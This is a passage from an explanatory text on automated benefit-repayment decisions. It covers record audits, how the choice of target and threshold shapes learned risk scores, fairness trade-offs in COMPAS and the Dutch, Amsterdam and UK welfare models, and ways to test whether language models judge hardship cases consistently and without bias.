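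The ruling has not taken effect because the government's appeal suspended it (Daily Maverick, 2026). At the Supreme Court of Appeal hearing on 25 August 2026, the government said that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (GroundUp, *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*). The appeal court had still not given judgment on 25 November, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The Institute for Economic Justice, one of the organisations that brought the case, alleges that the Treasury is pressing the agency to extend the same checks to grants for children, disabled people and older people (*SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August*, 2026).

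### Checking the repayment judge's records

For every field the program uses, the agency should write down what it means, who fills it in, when, and for what purpose. The programmer should ask the clerks who enter the data, because they may not use a field the way the manual describes. A clerk could easily have explained the "error source" field. For Robodebt, the written description would have shown that the program used income for the year, reported for tax purposes, while the rule called for income in each fortnight.

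The agency should also compare a sample of records with the original documents, such as payslips, letters and bank statements. Another database is a poor substitute, since the same mistake may have been copied into it. The sample should include many records of people whom the program would bill. Bad records often create discrepancies, so a program that looks for discrepancies will pick them out, and the error rate among the people it bills can be much higher than in the whole database.

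Records can contain errors even if a random sample of them has none. If 1.5 percent of the relevant records are wrong, a random sample of 200 still has about a 5 percent chance of containing no errors. An agency that finds no errors in such a sample can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1.5 percent, but among 100,000 bills that could still mean almost 1,500 wrong ones.

When a fact is missing, the program should record it as "unknown" rather than "no", and check whether the missing fact could change the result. Under the broad reading of the repayment rule, for example, a person who could not have known of the agency's error is excused whatever her savings are, so the program can close her case even if that field is empty. The night porter caused his own overpayment, so his case depends entirely on hardship. If his savings field is empty, the program should not send a bill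 until somebody has found out how much he has saved.

Finally, the agency should ask the person before it acts. Australia and Michigan both did this in some form, but they treated a failure to answer as settling the matter. If the porter does not reply, the agency should try another way of reaching him and then pass the file to an official. The official can look for other evidence, for example by asking the porter's employer for payslips, and bill him if that evidence supports a debt. If the agency instead cancelled every debt when someone failed to reply, people would soon learn to ignore its letters.

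The letter should also state the fact that the program relies on: "Our records say that you earned $500 in each fortnight from July to December. Is that right?" The cook could then answer that she was out of work. If the agency only asked her to confirm that she earned $13,000 last year, she would truthfully say yes, and the program would count her answer as support for a debt she does not owe.

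## Choosing what a learned score predicts and where to set the threshold

When an agency uses a learned model to judge repayment cases, somebody has to choose what the model predicts and how high a score must be before the agency acts on it. These two choices replace a written definition of hardship.

### How a computer fits a model to old cases

Suppose the agency has 5,000 old files. Each contains facts about a person, such as her savings, rent and number of children, and an outcome recorded as 1 or 0, called the target. A logistic regression, like the one behind Allegheny County's family score, multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results to get a total *t*, and calculates the probability that the target is 1 as 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

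The computer starts with arbitrary weights and scores each file. Each file's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the actual outcome. If the outcome was 1, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30. The computer then changes the weights slightly to lower the total penalty, and repeats the process until the total stops falling.

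Nothing in this procedure refers to hardship. The computer reproduces the target column as closely as it can, whatever officials put there, so the choice of column is the real specification. An agency that wants a hardship score has several candidates:

| Target | What a high score means | Whom it misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| A judge excused the person | Judges used to excuse people like her | People whom the old judges treated too harshly |
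| The person missed an instalment | She will probably default | A mother who skips meals to pay on time |
| The person fell behind with the rent after the bill | The bill will probably cost her the rent | A man who pays no rent but sells the car he needs for work |

If the cleaner borrowed from her sister to pay every instalment, the second column would record that repayment caused her no trouble. A model fitted to that column could predict its values almost perfectly and still predict hardship poorly.

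### When health costs stood in for illness

American hospitals have made this kind of mistake on a large scale. Many use commercial scores to choose very sick patients for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used score and the medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 percent of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45 percent.

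The developer had left race out of the inputs and had chosen the patient's total medical costs in the following year as the target. Insurers record these costs precisely, and they usually rise with illness. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an examiner who compared the scores with their target would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

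The researchers found the gap when they compared the scores with illness. At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. With the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, because they received less care. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, work and distrust of doctors.

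To test the effect of the target, the researchers fitted new models to the same kind of data and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top 3 percent of patients when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The illness model was less useful for a hospital that mainly wants to control spending, since the patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent under the cost model.

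The study's larger and better-known figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a simulation in which the researchers kept replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. It measures the size of the original gap, so a hospital should not expect a new target to produce that change.

Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had enrolled people at random among those with similar scores.

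A target can measure the right thing and still contain errors that differ between groups. Many poorer countries choose recipients of cash aid with a proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's living standard from facts that officials can easily check. *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries* (Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann, 2024) examined such tests with data from Tanzania and Malawi. The target is household consumption as reported in a survey, and errors in those reports made the formula more likely to misclassify small poor households as not poor. Comparing the formula's predictions with the same survey would not reveal the problem.

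### Outcomes that nobody observes

Earlier decisions determine which outcomes the data contain. A court learns whether a defendant returns to court only if it releases him, and a benefits agency learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if somebody investigates it. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper of that name.

Suppose 2 percent of claimants commit fraud, whether or not they are self-employed. Investigators distrust the self-employed, so they check a random 30 percent of them but only a random 5 percent of everyone else. They will find fraud among 0.6 percent of self-employed claimants and 0.1 percent of the others. If the programmer records everyone who wasn't checked as honest, the model will rate self-employed people as six times as risky. The agency will then check even more of them, and the next set of data will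 appear to confirm the score.

Fitting the model only to investigated claims would remove the false contrast in this example, because the investigators chose claims at random within each group. But real investigators choose the claims that look suspicious. A model fitted only to those claims has no information about ordinary ones and will probably overestimate how common fraud is.

The New York bail study partly avoided the problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. An agency can more simply investigate a random sample of claims that the model rates as safe. This costs money and troubles some honest people, but without it the agency cannot estimate how much fraud the model misses.

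### Where to set the threshold

A score leads to a decision only once someone sets a threshold. Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit, 1 percent of them fraudulently. At a certain threshold, the model flags 95 percent of the fraudulent claimants and clears 95 percent of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

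Only 95 of the 590 flags are right, or about 16 percent. The model wrongly flags a small share of honest people, but they outnumber guilty people 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false positives. If 10 percent of claimants committed fraud, the same model would flag 950 guilty and 450 honest people, and 68 percent of its flags would be right. An agency therefore can't tell from a vendor's accuracy figure what share of flags will be right unless it also knows the base rate, the share of its own claimants who committed fraud.

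Raising the threshold makes each flag more reliable, but the program misses more fraud. The results might look like this:

| Threshold | Guilty people flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Middle | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| High | 50 | 10 | 83% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Let *a* be the harm of investigating an honest person and *b* the harm of missing a guilty one. If a person has a probability *q* of being guilty, the expected harm is (1 − *q*)*a* from flagging them and *qb* from clearing them. Flagging does less expected harm when *q* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If missing a guilty person is four times as bad as investigating an honest one, the agency should flag everyone whose probability of guilt is above 20 percent.

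The numbers *a* and *b* are policy choices, so the head of policy should set them, though people disagree widely about them. For reoffending, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that a miss is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a wrong flag. Under the formula, those estimates put the threshold between about 6 percent and 28 percent.

The action that follows a flag also changes *a*. It may be acceptable for only 16 percent of flags to be right if an official then phones to ask about one payslip, but not if the program stops the benefit and accuses the person of fraud, as Michigan's did. Errors of the same kind can also do different amounts of harm. Dietrich and colleagues weight each error by the household's poverty and show that a more accurate formula can do more harm overall if its remaining errors fall on the very poor.

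The rule also assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20 of every 100 people with a score of 0.2 are guilty. Scores often stop being calibrated when an agency applies a model to a new population.

### Why error rates and the meaning of a flag conflict

Suppose an agency uses a score to flag people in two groups of 1,000 each. Half the people in group A are true cases, as are a fifth of those in group B. In both groups, the program catches 60 percent of the true cases, and 80 percent of the people it flags are true cases.

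| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases caught (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| All flags (80% right) | 375 | 150 |
| People wrongly flagged | 75 | 30 |
| People who are not true cases | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

An innocent person in group A is four times as likely to get a flag as an innocent person in group B. The programmer did not cause this by choosing bad weights, because the numbers follow from arithmetic. Let *p* be the base rate, *c* the share of true cases that the program catches, and *v* the share of its flags that are right. In a group of *N* people the program catches *cpN* true cases. For every right flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones, so it wrongly flags *cpN*(1 − *v*)/*v* people. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who are not true cases gives the formula that Chouldechova uses:

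false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

If *v* and *c* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ. The agency could equalise them only by accepting a difference in *v* or *c*.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the predicted outcome get the same average score in both groups, and people who don't have it also get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

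To see why, let *y* be the average score of true cases and *x* the average score of everyone else, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate *p*, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). Two groups with different values of *p* can share the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, in which case every score is correct. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the three conditions can nearly hold only if one of the two exceptions nearly does. The result applies to human judges who estimate risk as much as to computers.

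### The dispute over COMPAS

The theorem explains a public dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, compared defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black people.

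Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a fair score should mean the same thing whoever receives it, and by that test COMPAS did well. Among defendants it had rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended.

Both sets of figures can be true. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. The formula combines these base rates with Northpointe's figures for the share of flags that were correct and ProPublica's figures for the share of reoffenders who were missed. It gives false positive rates of 44 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants, almost exactly what ProPublica counted. Some critics said ProPublica had set the threshold too low, but Chouldechova also found a large gap at the higher threshold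 they preferred.

The two sides used measures that matter to different people. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know his chance of getting a high score, and that chance was about twice as high if he was Black. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and would be misled if that likelihood differed by race among defendants with the same score. Chouldechova shows how the first gap could affect sentences. If a high score added 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or 2.6, months longer on average than white defendants who would not. When a high score brings help instead of punishment, the same calculation measures how much the group with the higher rate benefits.

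For a program that sends bills or jails people, the false positive rate seems more important, because it measures how often the program harms people it should have left alone. But the argument holds only if the target is sound. COMPAS's critics and defenders both counted reoffending from official records. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the 51 percent is too high, and a score that matches the records equally well for both groups overstates the risk of Black defendants.

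*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset also included too many reoffenders, which raised its overall reoffending rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. Correcting this error lowers the share of flagged people who reoffended, but it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica relied.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

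Even after the agency has chosen a target, a threshold and a measure of fairness, more than one model may perform equally well on the data. Suppose two models each misjudge 100 people in 1,000, including 40 whom both misjudge. The models then give opposite answers for 120 people, 60 whom only the first misjudges and 60 whom only the second does. They are equally accurate, so the agency cannot use accuracy to choose between them.

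Charles Marx, Flavio du Pin Calmon and Berk Ustun named this predictive multiplicity and measured it in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). In ProPublica's COMPAS data, they found a model that was only 1 percent less accurate than the best model but gave a different answer for more than 17 percent of defendants. For 44 percent of defendants, at least one model of about that accuracy disagreed with the best model. They searched for models that disagreed, so models built independently by two teams would probably disagree less.

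Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that a model used everywhere gives a person the same arbitrary result each time. This is their answer to the objection that what happens to her already depends on which judge she gets.

Multiplicity can also help an agency. If several models are equally accurate, the agency can pick the one with the smallest gap between groups. It can also refit the model on different random samples of the old files and note whose results change. If the night porter's result changes with the sample, an official should decide his case.

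### Nationality in the Dutch childcare model

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a learned model to choose which childcare benefit applications to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), developers trained the model on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants without it got higher scores. The highest-scoring applications went to an official, who could not see why the model had selected them.

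Foreign parents had to be living in the country lawfully to qualify, but the Dutch tax authority could have checked that directly. It used nationality as a sign that the rest of the application might be wrong. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and, in December 2021, fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

Over six years the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The scandal brought down the government in 2021. The model was only one cause, as officials also treated all the clients of certain childminding agencies as suspects and demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over small mistakes.

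### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 and meant to avoid such a scandal. The city's caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to take over the initial screening, flag fewer people and be right more often.

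The developers used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. They fitted the model to about 3,400 past investigations and set the threshold at a score of 0.56. Then they ran it on recent applications and had experts investigate the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the original model, which look different depending on the measure:

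| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

These figures imply base rates of about 47 percent for Dutch and 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants, so the measures could not all have been equal across the two groups. The city chose the second measure, the share of each group that the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality at almost twice the rate of people with a Western one, although nationality was not one of its inputs. The inputs it did use evidently carried some of the same information.

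The developers then reweighted the old cases used to fit the model. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This almost closed the gap on the city's measure, but it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and made the model worse for parents, a group the city had not tested.

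A council of welfare recipients and advocates had urged the city to stop, arguing that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead in 2023 and ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It also wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, the reverse of the original bias. In November 2023 the alderman responsible ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

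A city research page on openresearch.amsterdam instead reports positive results on the chosen measures and attributes the project's end to the city council's concerns. The journalists' account is more convincing because it rests on counts the city itself supplied, and because the alderman told the council that he could not have defended a model with so much bias.

The model probably flagged too many applicants because more than half of the past investigations in its training data had found a problem, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of ordinary applicants. If about 7 percent is also the share who deserve investigation, and the two populations differ only in that share, an applicant who scores 0.56 has about a 9 percent chance of deserving investigation. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold would have fixed the excess of flags.

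Nobody has explained the reversed bias, and some of it may be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. If it wrongly flagged 200 men and 244 women, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 70.

Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Because the city had measured their bias, it could compare the model's bias with theirs. Stopping the pilot was reasonable given how poorly the model performed, but it left the caseworkers' bias in place.

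### The UK's model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a learned model to pick out requests that may be fraudulent, and an official then approves or refuses each one. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis obtained by campaigners showed disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

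DWP published detailed figures for the first time in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). They cover requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and compare each group with a reference group.

| Group | Reference group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
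| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| People reporting an illness | Others | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

DWP regards a higher referral rate as a good sign if the referrals are also correct more often, as they are for the youngest group. The model does not meet this test for people aged 55 to 65, who are referred far more often but correctly less often. Referrals of non-UK nationals are correct about as often as those of UK nationals, which meets Northpointe's standard of fairness. But if a group is referred 2.27 times as often and the same share of its referrals are wrong, its members are about 2.27 times as likely to be wrongly referred. For people aged 55 to 65, the figure must be above 2.8. DWP did not publish false positive rates. It could not test for differences by ethnicity, or by disability as legally defined, because too few of the people referred had answered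 its equality questions.

DWP said it would retrain the model but kept using it in the meantime. It argued that the model finds fraud about three times as efficiently as random checks, and that if an official approves a request after a referral, the person typically waits only one day longer. The savings so far are modest. National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports estimated savings of £4.4 million since May 2022, while the department paid out £800 million in advances in 2024–25 alone. In August, IMA (2026), the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, accepted that the safeguards were effective, relying on DWP's data and assurances from other public bodies.

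The department deals with selective labels better than Amsterdam did. Along with the requests the model flagged, it sends officials a random sample of those the model rated as low risk, without telling them which requests were flagged. The sample shows how much fraud the model misses, and hiding the flags keeps officials from refusing someone merely because of her score.

The model still predicts an official's decision. DWP counts a referral as correct whenever the official refuses the advance, so wrongly refusing an honest applicant counts as a success for the model. Any tendency among officials to refuse foreigners too readily would not show up in these statistics either. To detect such errors, the department would have to reinvestigate a random sample of the refusals, using officials who do not know how the first decision went.

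## Using a language model as the judge

The agency could give each file to a language model with an instruction in ordinary English, instead of writing a formula for hardship or fitting a score to old files. The instruction, which would then be the specification, might repeat the one-sentence repayment rule and add, "Read the file, decide whether this person must repay, and give your reasons."

The model can use facts for which a rule-based program's database has no field. If the cleaner writes that she skips meals to pay the rent, the model can take that into account. But it can also be put into use before anyone has decided what hardship means. A rule-based program won't run if the programmer leaves out the definition, whereas a language model will still decide cases. It resolves the ambiguity separately in each case, and the head of policy may never learn that there was a choice to make.

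### How one word gets several meanings

A language model writes its answer one piece of text at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the model has a 70 percent chance of answering "excused" on the night porter's file. Of 100 people with identical files, about 30 will get a bill, and no fact distinguishes them from the other 70. Some of the 30 may get it because the model applied the narrow reading, under which hardship excuses only the agency's victims, and others because it applied the broad reading but treated two months of unpaid rent as too little to count.

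The agency can often set the software to choose the most likely piece of text every time. Nearly all 100 people would then get the same result, but nobody would see that the case was close.

A more capable model would not necessarily remove the problem. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), Eric Alston and William Lehr describe "imprecision", where people agree on the facts but the legal standard doesn't determine whether the case meets it. Everyone may agree that the porter owes two months' rent but disagree about whether that is hardship. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) similarly criticizes Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, for asking ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over a trampoline, because the question presupposes one correct answer.

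### Measuring how far readings diverge

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how much models disagree about whether a written rule has been followed. They adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic published in 2023 for its Claude models, and asked five openly available models whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent of the conversations. Most statutes are less vague than that rule, though a term like "hardship" is almost as vague.

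The researchers tried two remedies. One was to tell all five models how to read the rule, using 12 strategies adapted from principles courts use to interpret statutes, such as keeping strictly to the text or reading it broadly to serve its purpose. On the five most divisive rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, without this guidance. But different strategies helped on different rules, and a strategy also changes the models' decisions. Without guidance, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, so an agency that added "read hardship narrowly" would probably bill more people.

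The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. Here the researchers gave one model each of the 12 strategies in turn and treated the results as the opinions of 12 interpreters. They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the interpreters say that a reply complies and the rest say that it doesn't, the entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The entropy is 0 if all 12 judgments agree, 1 if they split six to six, and 0.41 if one differs. A second model proposed new wordings for the rules, and the researchers favoured those that lowered the entropy. In 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting, the average entropy for five rules fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

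One rewritten rule shows how this can happen. The original said that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture, and the new version says that it must not "promote or condone" torture. A pancake recipe does not oppose torture, so interpreters could disagree about whether it satisfied the original. It plainly satisfies the new version, which is clearer partly because it requires less. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen rewrites with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, but a benefits lawyer might be stricter. Replacing "repayment would cause hardship" with "repayment would leave the person unable to pay the rent" would probably reduce disagreement too, but a man who can pay the rent but not for his insulin would then have to repay. An official with authority over policy should therefore sign any such rewrite, as she would sign a formula.

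### Judge AI and its successors

In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 American federal judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Across four versions of the file, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and precedent either supported or opposed the lower court's decision. The judges' decisions varied with the defendant's character, but precedent had no detectable effect.

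Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and got the opposite result. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, as had been true of law students who decided the case. They then tried several prompts meant to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a case in which a passenger is hurt in a traffic accident while getting a lift from a friend. A court had to decide which state's law applied. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the versions of the case differed in whether a rule or a standard governed that question, how sympathetic the parties were, and where the accident happened. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case did so about half the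 time.

That is strong evidence that a model can apply settled law more reliably than judges working under experimental conditions. It is weaker evidence about hardship, because the researchers could only score answers when the law gave a correct one. They also counted every departure from the law as an error, although a judge who applies a flexible standard may be using her discretion. Posner was ambivalent about the result. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

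The nearest test to hardship comes from Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*. They asked 26 models from six companies for the "reasonable" amount of 25 different things, such as the notice a landlord gives before entering a flat for repairs. Each model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers compared the answers with those of about 250 people they had recruited online. The models' answers mostly stayed within the range of human answers but usually varied much less. On the landlord's notice, most models said 24 hours almost every time, as if the standard were a fixed rule. Some typical answers also favoured the government or companies:

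| Question | People (median) | Models (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before deportation | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a person waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Months an employer can bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |
| Share of profits a car maker spends on additional safety features | 15% | 5% |

Bias could explain this, but the models may instead have repeated a figure from a statute that most of the public has never read, since American law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order. A model that rules on hardship could similarly borrow a definition from bankruptcy law. Patel and colleagues asked the models for only a number, without reasoning, and gave them almost no context, so a model that reads a whole file may do better.

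If the agency disagrees with the model's notion of hardship, it can change the instruction, but this may not work. Roth (2026), in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, reproduces the abstract of a study by Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim, who gave several models moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and told them which moral theory to apply. GPT-4 chose whatever saved the most people and essentially ignored an instruction to decide by duties. The later o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance duties against consequences when told to. Of the newer models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to human answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to instructions. Trolley problems are very different from benefit debts, but an agency that adds "give weight to the person's health" should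 still compare rulings with and without that sentence before assuming it has any effect.

### Four checks on one file

An examiner who can run the program but cannot see inside the model can still learn a good deal from a single file.

| Check | What she does with the porter's file | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat it | Runs the same file 20 times | The porter gets a bill in six of the runs |
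| Reword it | Asks "May he keep the money?" instead of "Must he repay?" | The two answers contradict each other |
| Change an irrelevant fact | Gives him another name, or puts the agency's argument last | The result changes |
| Test the stated reasons | Deletes the fact on which the ruling says it relies | The result stays the same |

### Repeating and rewording

Running a model on the same file repeatedly measures how much its answer depends on chance. Even 20 identical answers don't rule out variation, because a model with a 14 percent chance of giving the other answer on each run will still give 20 identical answers about one time in 20. In real cases, if the agency runs every file five times and sends an official any file on which the answers differ, it will catch about five in six of the files on which the model gives one answer 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent.

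Asking the model directly whether the law is unclear may be less reliable. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, whether the legal text in eight appeals was ambiguous, and its answer differed from the court's in four. Eight cases are too few to conclude much about newer models.

Rewording a question tests whether a model's answer depends on the phrasing. Jonathan Choi took five legal questions, had a model paraphrase each one 2,000 times, and found that answers depended considerably on the wording. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, extended this work to 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a policy that covers car "accessories" covers a GPS device. They asked 15 models about each dispute using nine versions of the question. Some versions reversed the order of "yes or no", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed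 that the policy did *not* cover the loss. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same answer to every version.

This result is now mostly out of date. The 15 models included one from 2019 and several very small ones, three of which gave the same answer to the plain question in all 138 disputes. GPT-4, the best model, gave the same answer to all nine questions in only five disputes, but to at least seven of the nine in 125. The researchers also took each model's answer from the probabilities of its first word. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that much of the sensitivity to wording in such tests comes from scoring methods like this one, and that modern models are more robust than researchers had believed. Purushothama and colleagues did compare their method with the models' written answers and found their method more dependable, so some of the instability was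 probably real.

The agency will use the same instruction for everyone, so the instruction's wording doesn't by itself treat two people differently. But people describe their circumstances in different ways. The porter might write "I'm skint and the landlord is after me", while a man with a lawyer sends a letter about "severe financial detriment". An examiner should therefore also reword the person's statement, keeping the facts the same, and see whether the ruling changes. If the better-written version gets a more favorable ruling, the program favors people who can afford help.

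### Changing a fact that should not matter

The order of the evidence should not affect a ruling. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six simplified criminal cases from Poland. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 received the incriminating and exonerating evidence in either order and rated guilt from 1 to 10, in 720 trials for each model and prompt. Both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. Judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people had done the same when they rated these cases in an earlier study. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025, than in GPT-4o. Making the models' output less random hardly changed the pattern, so an examiner who repeated the cases in only one order would have missed it.

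Instructions to be careful did not remove the effect of order. Telling GPT-4o to take its time reduced the effect by about a third of a point, while telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased the effect by about 0.4 points. The models had to answer with only a number, and a model that first writes out its reasoning might be less sensitive to order. An agency can run each file in both orders instead of relying on that.

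Researchers usually test a model for hiring bias by changing the applicant's name. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan put different names on more than 500 résumés and had three models rank them by how well they matched job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of the tests and names associated with Black people in 9 percent. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks asked newer models whether to interview an applicant and found a bias in the other direction. In a simple test, a short instruction against discrimination was enough to prevent bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, the models favoured Black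 and female applicants, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percent.

An employer can't tell from either study which way its own program is biased. The models, tasks and instructions all differed, and a few lines about company culture were enough to bring a bias back. To find out, the employer has to swap the applicants' names in its own program, using its real instruction and job descriptions. If the program compares applicants side by side, the employer should also swap their positions, because Padolsey warns in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that models can prefer an option because of where it appears.

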